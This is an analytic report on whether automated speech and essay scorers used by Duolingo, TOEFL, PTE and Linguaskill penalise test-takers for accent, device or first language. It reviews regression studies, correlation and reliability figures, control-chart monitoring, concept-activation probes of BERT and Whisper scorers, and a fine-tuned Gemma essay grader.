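A computer's operating system has nothing to do with pronunciation, so a real Windows penalty would be construct-irrelevant variance. Cai and colleagues treat the operating system as a rough indicator of socioeconomic position. Such a penalty could also create score differences between first-language groups that are unrelated to accent, if speakers of some languages more often use cheap microphones or take the test in noisy rooms.

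Every pronunciation scorer that Cai and colleagues compared, including Microsoft's commercial one, gave Windows users lower scores than Mac users with the same human rating. The gap was larger for the new scorer. They attribute this to its training data, which contained about 2.5 times as many recordings from Windows users as from Mac users. The Windows users also had lower human ratings, averaging −0.14 standard deviations, compared with +0.34 for Mac users. The scorer may therefore have learned to associate the sound of a Windows recording with poor pronunciation.

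The size of the rating gap makes this plausible. When a scorer cannot measure someone's pronunciation precisely, it can reduce its average error by moving the score towards the average for similar recordings. On a rough calculation, a scorer this accurate that could always identify Windows recordings would reduce its error by deducting about a tenth of a standard deviation from their scores.

Two other points weaken the case. Windows users have lower average ratings, so rating error alone would make a fair scorer look about 0.07 standard deviations too harsh on them. This would affect every scorer in the comparison, with a slightly larger effect on those that agree best with the raters. The difference in recording quality was modest. The average signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the voice with the background noise, was 31 decibels for Macs and 29 for Windows computers,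 with a standard deviation of 7 within each group. Many Windows recordings were therefore cleaner than the average Mac recording. Adding the signal-to-noise ratio to the regression would show how much of the gap recording quality explains.

Some of the effect of poor recordings may already be in the human ratings. Raters could exclude a recording with bad sound, but they might have mistaken slightly unclear sound for poorer pronunciation. Matching on the ratings would hide that part of the penalty.

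### The gap for Indo-Aryan speakers

Cai and colleagues offer the same explanation for the language families. The scorer may have learned to associate Indo-Aryan speakers' accent with lower ratings, because their human ratings averaged −0.127 standard deviations, compared with +0.009 for everyone else.

The numbers fit less well here. The difference in ratings was only 0.14 standard deviations, so a scorer that always recognised the accent and used it to reduce its average error would deduct about 0.03. Rating error would add only about 0.02. With the number of Indo-Aryan recordings available, the regression would usually need a gap of about 0.09 to reach statistical significance.

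Cai and colleagues suggest that the speech recogniser or the model that identifies individual sounds might also be responsible. The recogniser seems the less likely cause. Whisper supplied the transcripts, and in McGuire's audit it made fewer errors with Hindi speakers than with any other group of learners, though the audit included only four Hindi speakers.

Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers tested 13 language families and counted any result with a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Even if the scorer treated all the families equally, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one false positive. Two would be less likely but not extraordinary. The simplest way to check whether chance explains the result would be to test a new sample of Indo-Aryan speakers.

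### The fixes that Duolingo described

The 2025 article described the scorer as experimental, with limitations that needed attention before operational use. In a later summary, Duolingo described four measures: balancing the training data across devices and language backgrounds, simulating a variety of recording conditions, adding more accented speech, and monitoring bias during training. The summary included no new figures for the Windows gap or the language gaps, so outsiders can't tell how well the measures worked in the updated scorer.

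The benefit of balancing depends on what Duolingo balanced. Even with equal numbers of Windows and Mac recordings, the Windows recordings could still have lower average ratings, and the scorer could still learn to associate Windows with poor pronunciation. To prevent this, the developers would need similar proportions of good and poor pronunciation on both kinds of computer, and likewise across language families.

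Developers can address the problem more directly by adding background noise to training recordings and keeping the original ratings. The scorer is then trained on the same pronunciation with the same rating in both clear and noisy sound. Developers can also use the altered recordings as a test, because a fair scorer should give both versions nearly the same score as long as the words remain easy to understand.

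The extra accented speech came with "estimated scores". If those estimates came from an earlier scorer that underrated an accent, training on them could preserve the error.

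## What the providers of commercial tests report

Test providers hold the recordings, the scores and usually the first language of everyone who takes their tests, so they could run nearly all the comparisons described so far on their own scorers. But their public documents mostly report a high correlation between machine and human scores, which does little to show whether the machine treats accents equally.

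### TOEFL since January 2026

From August 2019, a human rater and the SpeechRater software both scored every TOEFL speaking answer, according to an ETS statement quoted by TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation site. The human judged content, meaning and language as a whole, while the software measured linguistic features. ETS introduced a new version of the test on 21 January 2026. Its speaking section takes about eight minutes and has 11 items, each marked from 0 to 5 (ETS, *Updated TOEFL iBT Test Overview*, 2025). Test-takers repeat seven sentences and answer four questions from a recorded interviewer.

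Human raters now have a smaller role in scoring the TOEFL iBT speaking section. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) states that an AI engine scores the answers and that human ratings are used to train and oversee it. Manna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual*, add that human raters score the answers for which the engine's confidence is low and regularly review a random sample. They also write that more than one rater scores each test-taker's responses, but they don't give the share of answers this covers. Ren et al. (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, conclude that the extent of human scoring is not public. IELTS, a competitor, published their comparison, but the ETS documents support this conclusion.

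An accent could affect several features that the engine measures, including the correctness of pronunciation and the "naturalness" of rhythm and stress, which depends on whose speech the developers took as natural. For the repeated sentences, which carry 35 of the 55 raw points, the engine also counts correctly repeated words. If the recogniser misidentifies an accented word, the speaker may lose credit for repeating it. Developers can reduce such errors by giving the recogniser the expected sentence, but if it relies on that sentence too heavily, it will credit words that the speaker didn't say.

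Ren et al. also point out that none of the features listed for the interview directly measures whether an answer addresses the question, although the scoring guide requires answers to do so. In Loukina and colleagues' data, a scorer without content features may have disadvantaged groups whose content was better than their delivery. Until 2026, a human rater could make up for that gap on every TOEFL answer.

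Manna and colleagues cite one result on first language, from an internal ETS memo, which found that the automated scoring "did not unfairly disadvantage major L1 subgroups" that had large enough samples in the field test. They don't name the languages, the fairness measure or the size of any differences. This makes the result hard to interpret, because the same scorer can pass one fairness measure and fail another. Leaving out small groups avoids unreliable estimates, but the scorer may work worst for the people in those groups. Baker and Hawn's *Algorithmic Bias in Education* uses the term "representational bias" for poor predictions about groups with too few examples in the training data.

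The manual has more detail on gender. An analysis of differential item functioning covered 1,454 tasks and flagged 10 of the 189 speaking tasks, compared with 5 of the 624 reading tasks. Test developers reviewed the flagged tasks and found no gender bias in their content. A content review like this could not rule out accent bias, since the scoring can be biased even when the question is fair.

Manna and colleagues also list evidence that could support a future claim of unbiased scoring, including that the scores of defined subgroups "do not differ". Taken literally, this would mean comparing group averages without accounting for ability.

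### PTE Academic and Versant

Pearson's PTE Academic is a computer-based test for university admission and migration. In a white paper, Pearson (2019) explains that its scoring system, Ordinate, learns to predict human marks for content, vocabulary, language use, pronunciation, fluency and intonation. Pearson also sells the Versant tests, which use the same technology, and says the Versant speaking and listening test needs no human examiner.

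In the white paper, Pearson makes the unusually strong claim that the speech processor "has been trained on more than 126 different accents" and can deal with them all equally. Pearson gives no scores, error rates or sample sizes for any first language to support this. The number of accents is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the white paper, 126 is the number of countries the field-test participants came from, and they spoke "more than 90" languages. In slides for a teachers' conference, Suzuki (2017) gives 126 as the number of first languages and 158 as the number of countries of birth.

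Including an accent in the training data doesn't guarantee equal treatment for its speakers. Ten thousand test-takers spread evenly over 126 accents would give about 80 speakers of each, and the real distribution was surely less even, so some accents would have fewer. Pearson also acknowledges that the machine will give a low pronunciation score to a speaker whom typical raters would mark down for a very heavy accent, so Ordinate's scores can reproduce the raters' prejudices.

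Pearson adds that poor pronunciation does not influence the grammar and vocabulary scores. The company could test this claim by scoring the same answers from automatic and human transcripts and comparing the score differences across first languages.

Pearson has changed PTE Academic since then. In 2022 it added software that detects memorised answers to two speaking tasks and scores them zero. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, describe a further layer of review by human raters. On 7 August 2025 Pearson introduced two new speaking tasks: responding to a situation and summarising a group discussion. Pearson (2025) still described the test as "primarily AI scored", with human experts helping to detect copied or unoriginal answers. Reviewers who look for memorised text may not notice when the machine has misjudged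 an accent.

A scorer's reputation can affect test-takers even if the scorer is fair. According to Hughes and Clesham, some people have been told that the system prefers certain ways of speaking, so they imitate a British accent, talk like a robot or speak unnaturally fast. Publishing results for each accent would give them a reason to stop.

### Linguaskill and the Duolingo English Test

Cai and colleagues summarise what Cambridge has disclosed about CASE, the scorer for Linguaskill's general speaking test. Version 1.9 measures intelligibility, intonation, fluency, vocabulary and grammar, but the exact features are not public. Cambridge researchers supported its use with figures on how often the machine and human raters gave the same grade. Such figures cannot show whether the disagreements mainly affected speakers of certain first languages.

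Duolingo's speaking scorer combines features for content, coherence, vocabulary, grammar, fluency and pronunciation. In the version Cai and colleagues describe as current in 2025, it measured accuracy by the speech recogniser's confidence score for its transcript. They call this score a proxy for intelligibility, but it can also reflect how much the recogniser was trained on the speaker's accent.

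Duolingo's researchers also published the regression results for their experimental pronunciation scorer, which included lower scores for two language families. Pearson's white paper reports no test that could have found such a difference, so the public documents don't show that Pearson's scoring has less of an accent problem than Duolingo's.

### Why the headline figures are not comparable

Providers' agreement figures look like entries in a league table, but they measure different things.

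| Test | Reported agreement | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| PTE Academic | Correlation of 0.96 | Overall measures of speaking |
| PTE Academic | Correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 | Scores for pronunciation and for fluency |
| TOEFL before 2026 | Correlation of 0.85 | Speaking section scores |
| TOEFL from 2026 | Correlation of 0.89 | Single answers, with two human ratings averaged |
| Linguaskill | 56.8% exact, 96.6% within one grade | Grades |

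Pearson's 0.96 comes from the 2019 white paper, and Pearson also advertises it next to a count of more than 400,000 spoken responses. The company calculated its overall writing measure by adding up a person's marks for every trait on every answer, and presumably did the same for speaking. Slides from Pearson (2018) give the lower correlations for pronunciation and fluency. Accent most directly affects the pronunciation score, so the pronunciation correlation of 0.81 is more relevant. It comes from a sample of 158, little more than one for each of the 126 accents.

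Correlations also depend on the spread of ability among test takers. If two scorers are typically half a grade off, their scores will correlate strongly with the true grades in a group that ranges from beginners to near-native speakers, because half a grade is small compared with the differences between people. The same errors will produce a much weaker correlation among applicants who are all at about the same level. The new TOEFL covers all six CEFR levels, which probably helps explain why two human raters' scores correlated at 0.96 on single answers. The repeated sentences also help, since raters can check them against a known text.

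Linguaskill's 56.8% is the rate at which human and machine gave exactly the same grade, not a correlation. If a grade boundary is at 3, a human 2.9 and a machine 3.1 count as a disagreement, but a 3.1 and a 3.9 count as agreement. The rate is a poor guide to the correlation, which also depends on how widely test-takers' scores vary. A rough calculation can assume equally wide grades and normally distributed differences between human and machine scores, with an average of zero. Exact agreement of 56.8% would then go with a correlation of about 0.75 if test-takers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 grades, and about 0.9 if the standard deviation were 1.3 grades.

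The comparison with human raters is more informative, and for the new TOEFL it favours the humans. The machine's scores correlated at 0.89 with the average of two human ratings, while single human ratings correlated with each other at 0.96. After correction for rating error, the machine's scores correlate at about 0.90 with the mark that a large panel of raters would give, compared with 0.98 for one human rater's scores. About 19% of the variation in the machine's scores for single answers is therefore unrelated to the panel's mark, compared with 4% for a human's. That 19% could easily include an accent penalty, though it may be harmless noise.

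In studies of other automated speech scorers, the correlation between machine and human scores varied with what was compared. Across 67 studies published between 2007 and 2024, the average correlation was 0.65. It was 0.72 for speakers' total scores, 0.56 for single answers, and 0.61 for pronunciation alone. Correlations were higher when the human raters agreed better with one another. Test providers and other institutions also reported higher correlations than private researchers (0.68 against 0.57). Institutions may build better scorers, but they may also have better human ratings and more freedom to choose what to publish. The studies overall showed signs of publication bias.

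### How averaging raises a correlation and leaves a bias in place

A short calculation shows why a correlation of 0.96 is compatible with an accent penalty. Let people's true speaking ability have a standard deviation of 1. On each answer, the human mark and the machine score both equal the person's ability plus independent random error with a variance of 0.5. If $n$ is the number of answers averaged for each person, the correlation between average human and machine scores is

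$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5/n}$$

For a single answer, this gives 0.67, close to the 0.66 between two raters in Loukina and colleagues' data. For the 11 answers in the new TOEFL speaking section, it gives 0.96.

Suppose the machine deducts 0.3 from every answer by speakers with a certain accent, while the human raters deduct nothing for the accent. These speakers make up a tenth of the test-takers and are, on average, as able as everyone else.

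| Answers averaged | Correlation, fair machine | Correlation, biased machine | Typical random error in machine average | Accent deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Averaging scores over several answers makes random errors partly cancel out, because some are positive and others negative. The deduction lowers these speakers' scores on every answer, so averaging doesn't reduce it. It is small compared with the random error on a single answer, but larger than the random error over 11 answers. Even so, the correlation over 11 answers is much higher than for a single answer and almost the same as for a fair machine.

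Real penalties may vary from task to task. The variation would partly average out, as it does with biases that differ between raters, but the average penalty would remain.

Other measures of reliability also fail to detect this kind of bias. Manna and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the new TOEFL speaking section and a standard error of 0.22 on its six-point scale. They calculated the reliability with coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently people perform across the questions. A person who loses 0.3 points on every answer still performs consistently, so the deduction adds nothing to the reported error. In the example above, it would slightly raise the reliability.

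### Monitoring a scorer in use

A scorer can also become unfair after launch, for example when the developer updates the recogniser or more people from a certain country take the test. In *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses*, Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018) describe how to use charts and statistics to monitor SpeechRater and the human raters during live testing. They recommend analysing performance on individual questions and for subgroups of test-takers as well as overall.

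One tool for this is the Shewhart control chart, which manufacturers have long used to notice when a machine drifts. The analyst plots a statistic for each batch, such as the average machine score minus the average human score. The analyst uses past batches to set a centre line, with limits three standard errors above and below it. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

Suppose each batch contains 900 answers with both kinds of score, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The limits for the batch average are then 0.06 points either side of the centre line. If an update causes the machine to deduct 0.3 points from Vietnamese speakers, who give 5% of the answers, the batch average falls by only 0.015 points, which is too little to raise an alarm.

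A separate chart for Vietnamese speakers would use 45 answers per batch. Its limits would be wider, at 0.27 points, but the 0.3-point drop would still cross them in roughly two batches out of three. Monitoring can therefore detect an accent penalty if the provider keeps a chart for each first language and has enough human-marked answers.

A control chart detects change, so it would miss a bias that had been constant from the start. If SpeechRater had scored Vietnamese speakers too low since its first day, the past batches used to set the centre line would already include the penalty. To find a constant bias, the provider has to compare the centre line with zero and allow for the pull towards the average that produced false alarms in the simulated scorers.

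The 2026 changes to TOEFL make this kind of monitoring harder. When every answer had both a human mark and a machine score, ETS had the data to chart every language. If raters now check, for example, a random 2% of answers, ETS would need about 4,100 test-takers to collect 45 checked answers from a group that makes up 5% of them, and over 200,000 for a group that makes up 0.1%. ETS could solve this by checking more answers from speakers of less common languages.

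An auditor needs a planned sample of answers, not just those the engine passes to human raters because its confidence in the score is low. If confidence is often low for an accent, human raters will mark more of its speakers' answers, which protects those speakers from the machine's errors but exposes them to any prejudice among the raters. If the engine gives an accent low scores with high confidence, it won't pass those answers to human raters, even though they are the ones an auditor most needs to see.

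### What one failed test can show

In 2017, news outlets reported that a native English speaker had missed the PTE fluency score required for an Australian visa. The story is striking because it seems to show, without any statistics, that the machine is wrong, since it couldn't recognise a native speaker as fluent.

A native speaker's failing fluency score doesn't by itself show that the machine was wrong. Native speakers also hesitate, restart sentences and lose track of what they were saying when they have to describe a chart into a microphone, and a fluency score is supposed to reflect how they spoke that day. A visa threshold can also be very demanding. Several trained raters could settle whether the machine was wrong by marking the same recordings without knowing its scores. If they all gave much higher marks, the machine probably scored this speaker too low.

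It would still be unclear whether accent was the reason. Pearson's slides give a correlation of 0.82 between machine and human scores for fluency. At that level, even a scorer with no group bias would place about one person in 20 at least a standard deviation below their human score. A test taken by many thousands of people will produce many such cases, and those involving native speakers are the most likely to make the news.

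The case suggests a useful experiment, in which a provider could give the test to a few hundred native speakers from places such as Ireland, India, Nigeria and the United States, and have raters from several countries mark the same recordings. The speakers' grammar and vocabulary would vary much less than learners' do, so large differences in the machine's scores but not in the raters' would suggest an effect of accent or recording conditions. The results might not apply to learners, whose accents come with other features of learner speech, but a scorer that showed such differences would be hard to defend.

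## Probes inside scoring models

Researchers who have a copy of a neural scorer can look inside it for signs of a speaker's first language. Finding them wouldn't prove bias, because a model can represent a property without using it in its output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models on ordinary sentence pairs and others only on past-tense pairs, where tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify a sentence's tense from each model's internal state. In one design, the probe was right 82.9% of the time for the ordinary model and 82.8% for the past-tense model, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

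Much of this information came from the word representations that the models started with, which were pre-trained on general text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these representations with random numbers in a similar experiment, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Speech scorers also start from pre-trained models, such as BERT or Whisper, so they may contain information about a speaker's first language before anyone trains them on test scores.

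### How concept activation vectors work

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method to test whether an image classifier uses a concept, for example whether stripes make it more likely to output "zebra". The method has three steps when applied to a speech scorer and Dutch speakers.

First, the researcher runs many speakers' answers through the scorer and records the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network produces. A layer with 600 units produces 600 numbers per speaker, which are the coordinates of a point in 600-dimensional space.

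Next, the researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the Dutch speakers' points from everyone else's. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the *concept activation vector* is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the Dutch speakers' side.

Finally, the researcher compares this vector with the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the activations would raise the score fastest. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, averaged over speakers:

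$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}_i\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the concept activation vector, $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the gradient for speaker $i$, and $N$ is the number of speakers. An alignment of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

In a layer with only two units, one might respond to a wide vocabulary and the other to Dutch-sounding vowels. If Dutch speakers differ from others only in their vowels, the Dutch direction is (0, 1). A scorer that counts only vocabulary has the gradient (1, 0), so the alignment is 0, even though a probe could identify Dutch speakers from the layer. If the scorer also gives the vowels half as much weight as vocabulary, the gradient becomes (1, 0.5) and the alignment rises to 0.45.

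Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of examples will produce a vector. So they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random comparison images, and rejected concepts that did not give consistent results.

### A check with a planted bias

Wei, Gales and Knill (2021), in *Analysing Bias in Spoken Language Assessment Using Concept Activation Vectors*, applied the method to speech scoring, where the output is a score instead of a category. They tested it on an ordinary scorer and on one they had deliberately biased. When the method found a strong bias in the training data, the scorer also showed that bias on separate answers marked by experts.

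Wei and colleagues proposed the method as a screening tool. Collecting enough expert marks to check for every possible bias is impractical, so a provider could use the vectors to decide which groups to check first. Their experiment supports that use for strong biases, but it does not show how small a bias the method can detect. Their scorer also used hand-made features, which are simpler to analyse than the internal layers of a large neural network.

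### A text scorer and a speech scorer

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) applied the method to two neural scorers. The main data came from BULATS, a Cambridge test of business English in which candidates answered six short questions about themselves and their work. Human examiners marked the answers from 0 to 6. The analysis used 1,657 speakers from the training set.

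One scorer was a BERT model that received only transcripts, and the other was built on Whisper and received both audio and transcripts. On separate evaluation data, the BERT scores correlated with the examiners' marks at 0.76 and the Whisper scores at 0.79.

Labroo and colleagues examined two layers near the output of each scorer. The table shows how well a linear classifier could identify each first language from those layers. Each figure is a balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage correct among speakers of that language and the percentage correct among everyone else, so guessing gives 50%.

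| First language | Average mark compared with everyone else | BERT, 600 units | BERT, 20 units | Whisper, 2,048 units | Whisper, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +0.82 | 66.2% | 65.6% | 88.5% | 70.5% |
| Italian | +0.35 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 64.9% | 50.0% |
| Polish | +0.32 | 51.7% | 50.0% | 81.8% | 50.4% |
| Japanese | −0.31 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 50.0% |
| Thai | −0.35 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.5% | 50.0% |
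| Gujarati | −0.45 | 59.2% | 66.4% | 88.9% | 70.7% |
| Arabic | – | 50.8% | 50.0% | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| French | – | 57.6% | 57.6% | 72.0% | 54.5% |

Probes detected every first language to some extent in Whisper's 2,048-unit layer. They found much less information about first language in BERT, which fits Kwako's finding that transcripts of American pupils' speech contained little of it.

The Whisper accuracies are probably too high, because Labroo and colleagues measured them on the same speakers they used to train the classifiers. With 2,048 numbers for each of 1,657 speakers, a linear classifier can normally separate any two groups perfectly, even random ones. The researchers used a penalty that restrains this kind of overfitting but did not report accuracy on new speakers. Whisper's numbers probably still contain some information about first language, because the classifier did far better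 on Thai speakers than on Italian speakers (81.5% against 64.9%). The two groups were about the same size, so overfitting alone would not explain the difference.

Labroo and colleagues then measured alignment for Dutch and Gujarati, the only first languages they considered recoverable from both BERT layers. Alignment with Dutch was 0.09 in BERT's 600-unit layer and 0.48 in its 20-unit layer, compared with 0.04 in Whisper's 2,048-unit layer and 0.11 in its 64-unit layer. (They report one minus the alignment, so 0.48 appears in their paper as 0.52.) For Gujarati, the strongest alignment in any layer was −0.10, in BERT's 20-unit layer.

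Labroo and colleagues conclude that Whisper represented far more about speakers' backgrounds than BERT did but was almost insensitive to that information, while BERT's alignments reflected the differences in average marks between language groups. The contrast may be partly due to training data rather than the design of the scorers. The Whisper scorer was an existing model, fine-tuned by its developer on another collection of learner speech, Speak & Improve, where first language and marks may be related differently. They could not repeat the first-language analysis on that collection because it does not record first languages.

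### Comparing the alignments with chance

The alignments of 0.48 and 0.04 are not directly comparable, because they come from layers of very different sizes. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show in *Mathematics of Data Science* that the squared cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$. A chance alignment is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions and 0.22 in 20.

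The chance figures and multiples in this table are a new calculation, not one that Labroo and colleagues made.

| Layer | Alignment with Dutch | Typical chance alignment | Multiple of chance | Alignment with CEFR level B2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 600 units | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| BERT, 20 units | 0.48 | 0.22 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| Whisper, 2,048 units | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
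| Whisper, 64 units | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

A random direction would align with the gradient at least as strongly as the Dutch direction, positively or negatively, about 3% of the time in either BERT layer. The figure is about 7% in Whisper's larger layer and more than a third in its smaller layer. None of the Gujarati alignments is larger than a typical chance alignment.

The same comparison with chance weakens another finding. Labroo and colleagues report that BERT becomes more sensitive to proficiency closer to its output, citing a rise in alignment with reaching level A2 from 0.19 to 0.54. But the layers also shrink from 600 units to 20, which raises the alignment expected by chance. As a multiple of chance, the alignment falls from 4.7 to 2.4. They also mention a very slight sensitivity against women in BERT's 20-unit layer. That alignment was −0.11, half the size of a typical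 chance alignment, and the classifier had identified gender with only 51.8% accuracy.

The chance figures are only a rough guide, since a trained network doesn't use its dimensions evenly. The 20-unit layer is trained to predict scores, so speakers' activations probably differ most along the scoring direction, and a classifier for any group of speakers might align with that direction more often than a random vector would. It would be better to compare against classifiers trained on shuffled language labels, with many shuffles and a new classifier each time. Labroo and colleagues repeated their measurements with five random seeds and got similar results for Dutch, but that shows only that the measurement is repeatable.

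A low alignment also does not prove that a concept has no effect on the score. The Whisper scorer clearly depends on proficiency, since its scores correlate with the examiners' marks at 0.79. But its alignment with reaching level B2 was only 0.07 in the larger layer and 0.11 in the smaller one, where its alignment with Dutch was also 0.11. This is partly because a cosine measures only direction. The effect on the score also depends on how steeply the score rises and how far apart the groups' activations are. If the groups are far apart, even a small alignment can correspond to a score difference that matters to a candidate.

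### Dutch speakers also had higher marks

Even an alignment well above chance would not show that the BERT scorer favours Dutch speakers. Their marks averaged 4.46, compared with 3.64 for everyone else, so a classifier that identifies Dutch speakers can do so using signs of good English.

In the two-unit layer, if Dutch speakers differ from others in vocabulary as well as vowels, the Dutch direction might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Its alignment with a scorer that counts only vocabulary would then be 0.6, which is misleading because the vowels have no effect on the score.

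Ability could explain most of the probes' success in identifying Dutch speakers from BERT's layers. The published figures imply that marks had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If marks are roughly normally distributed, a classifier given only each person's mark would identify Dutch speakers with a balanced accuracy of about 63%, compared with 66% from BERT's layers. For Gujarati speakers, the same calculation gives 57%, compared with 59% and 66% from BERT's layers, so the 20-unit layer may represent something about them besides ability. Probes of Whisper's larger layer identified both groups with almost 90% accuracy, far more than ability would explain, although overfitting inflates that figure.

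Labroo and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to a concept doesn't imply unfairness when the concept is correlated with proficiency. The alignments were positive for the high-scoring Dutch speakers and mostly negative for the low-scoring Gujarati speakers. This fits an explanation based on ability, but a scorer that used first language as a shortcut would produce the same pattern.

Researchers could reduce the confusion by training the classifier on groups with the same distribution of marks. *Beyond Genre* (2025), which examines whether singers' gender and language affect how music models represent genre, similarly uses training sets balanced to control for genre. BULATS would allow such matching for Dutch, since it has only 135 Dutch speakers and more than 1,500 others to match them with. Rating error and any bias the examiners share would remain a problem, as in other matched comparisons.

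Balancing the language groups on marks may not be enough, because the groups could also differ in age, occupation or recording equipment. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that concept activation vectors can be entangled with other concepts and inconsistent across layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

Large networks often represent more properties than they have units, so the directions for different properties overlap. Labroo and colleagues tried to separate these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts each set of activations into a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. For BERT's 20-unit layer, the list had 80 numbers, and at most 16 could be non-zero. The researchers trained the classifiers on these lists and converted the resulting directions back into the original space to measure alignment.

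The classifiers became more accurate, but most alignments moved closer to zero. Alignment with Dutch in BERT's 20-unit layer fell from 0.48 to 0.08. Labroo and colleagues explain that an autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations, so nothing in its training preserves the part of a direction that affects the score. They suggest training future autoencoders to preserve the score as well.

Another possible explanation for the drop in the Dutch alignment is that the autoencoder separated being Dutch from speaking English well, so ability no longer contributed to the alignment. Alignments with the three proficiency levels in the same layer fell much less, from an average of 0.38 to 0.31. But chance alignment is typically 0.22, so these numbers are too noisy to choose between the explanations.

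### Changing the activations directly

Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a concept by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on its output. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes audits that add a concept's direction to the activations. It reports that this had little effect on other task-relevant variables and isolated the concept better than a test based only on inputs and outputs.

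In a speech scorer, a researcher could shift the activations of non-Dutch speakers towards the Dutch side by the average distance between the groups and measure how much their scores rose. This would give the effect in points on the test's own scale, which an alignment cannot. But if the Dutch direction also reflects ability, the shift would make the speakers look more proficient as well as more Dutch, so the researcher would still need a direction learned from groups of equal ability. The researcher could instead change the answer itself, as experiments on LLM judges do. With speech, that means producing the same answer in two accents without making either version harder to understand.

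## Language models that score learners' writing and speech

Most of the scorers described so far were built for one kind of test. A general-purpose language model can grade an answer without being built for the test, because it has already learned from vast amounts of text and, in some cases, sound. It may also have picked up associations between ways of speaking and ability that no test provider intended.

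### How the model learns to grade and what it receives

A developer can *prompt* a language model to score a learner's answer by giving it the rubric and the answer. The developer can also *fine-tune* the model first, by training it further on answers that people have already rated. Both methods rely on the standard of good English that the model acquired in its general training, but a fine-tuned model also learns from the raters, including any prejudice they share.

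Either kind of model can work from text or from sound, and the input determines how a first language can affect the score.

| Input | What can reveal a first language |
|---|---|
| Essay | Word choice, grammar, spelling and organisation |
| Transcript of speech | Word choice, grammar and the recogniser's errors |
| Transcript with timing data | The same, plus pauses and speed |
| Recording | Word choice, grammar, pauses, speed and the accent itself |

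A recording also contains much that has nothing to do with the speaker's English. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six speech judges in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* and found that they consistently preferred louder audio.

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models*, compared several of these options on Linguaskill, the Cambridge test. They gave a learner's recording to Qwen2-Audio, a general-purpose model that accepts audio, and had it choose among six descriptions of ability labelled A to F. Without fine-tuning, it mostly chose C or D, and its scores for the whole general English test correlated with the examiners' marks at 0.64. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.954, slightly above the 0.942 of a BERT grader that received only transcripts.

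*Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* also found that a prompted audio model used only part of the scale. On 5,000 recordings, its scores for accuracy, fluency and prosody exactly matched the human scores about a quarter of the time, and it rarely gave less than 7 out of 10 for accuracy or fluency. A grader that gives almost everyone a similar mark will show small gaps between language groups, even if it is unfair.

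One part of Linguaskill shows how much pronunciation can affect a transcript. Candidates read eight sentences aloud, so their word choice and grammar are fixed in advance. The BERT grader's scores for this part still correlated with the examiners' marks at 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the fine-tuned audio model. The differences between transcripts that help the BERT grader predict marks must come mainly from misread words and recognition errors, and unclear or unfamiliar pronunciation makes recognition errors more likely.

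### Gemma and 12,100 TOEFL essays

Accent cannot affect the scoring of written essays. For *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, on 480 rated TOEFL essays about two topics. The model then scored 12,100 essays from a public collection, including 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. These essays covered eight topics that were absent from the training essays.

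At least two ETS raters had marked each essay on a five-point scale, but the public collection gives only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). Gemma's score fell in the right band for 77.8% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.70. Accuracy was about the same on all eight topics and varied little by first language, from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers.

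However, Gemma scored essays too high for some first languages and too low for others. Gayed compared the scores of essays in the same ETS band and expressed each language's average difference in standard deviations.

| First language | Rated low by ETS | Rated high by ETS | Gemma's offset within bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.4% | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 2.6% | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 5.7% | 41.8% | +0.32 |
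| Spanish | 7.2% | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 8.2% | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 8.5% | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 14.9% | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 8.9% | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 15.4% | 23.0% | −0.34 |
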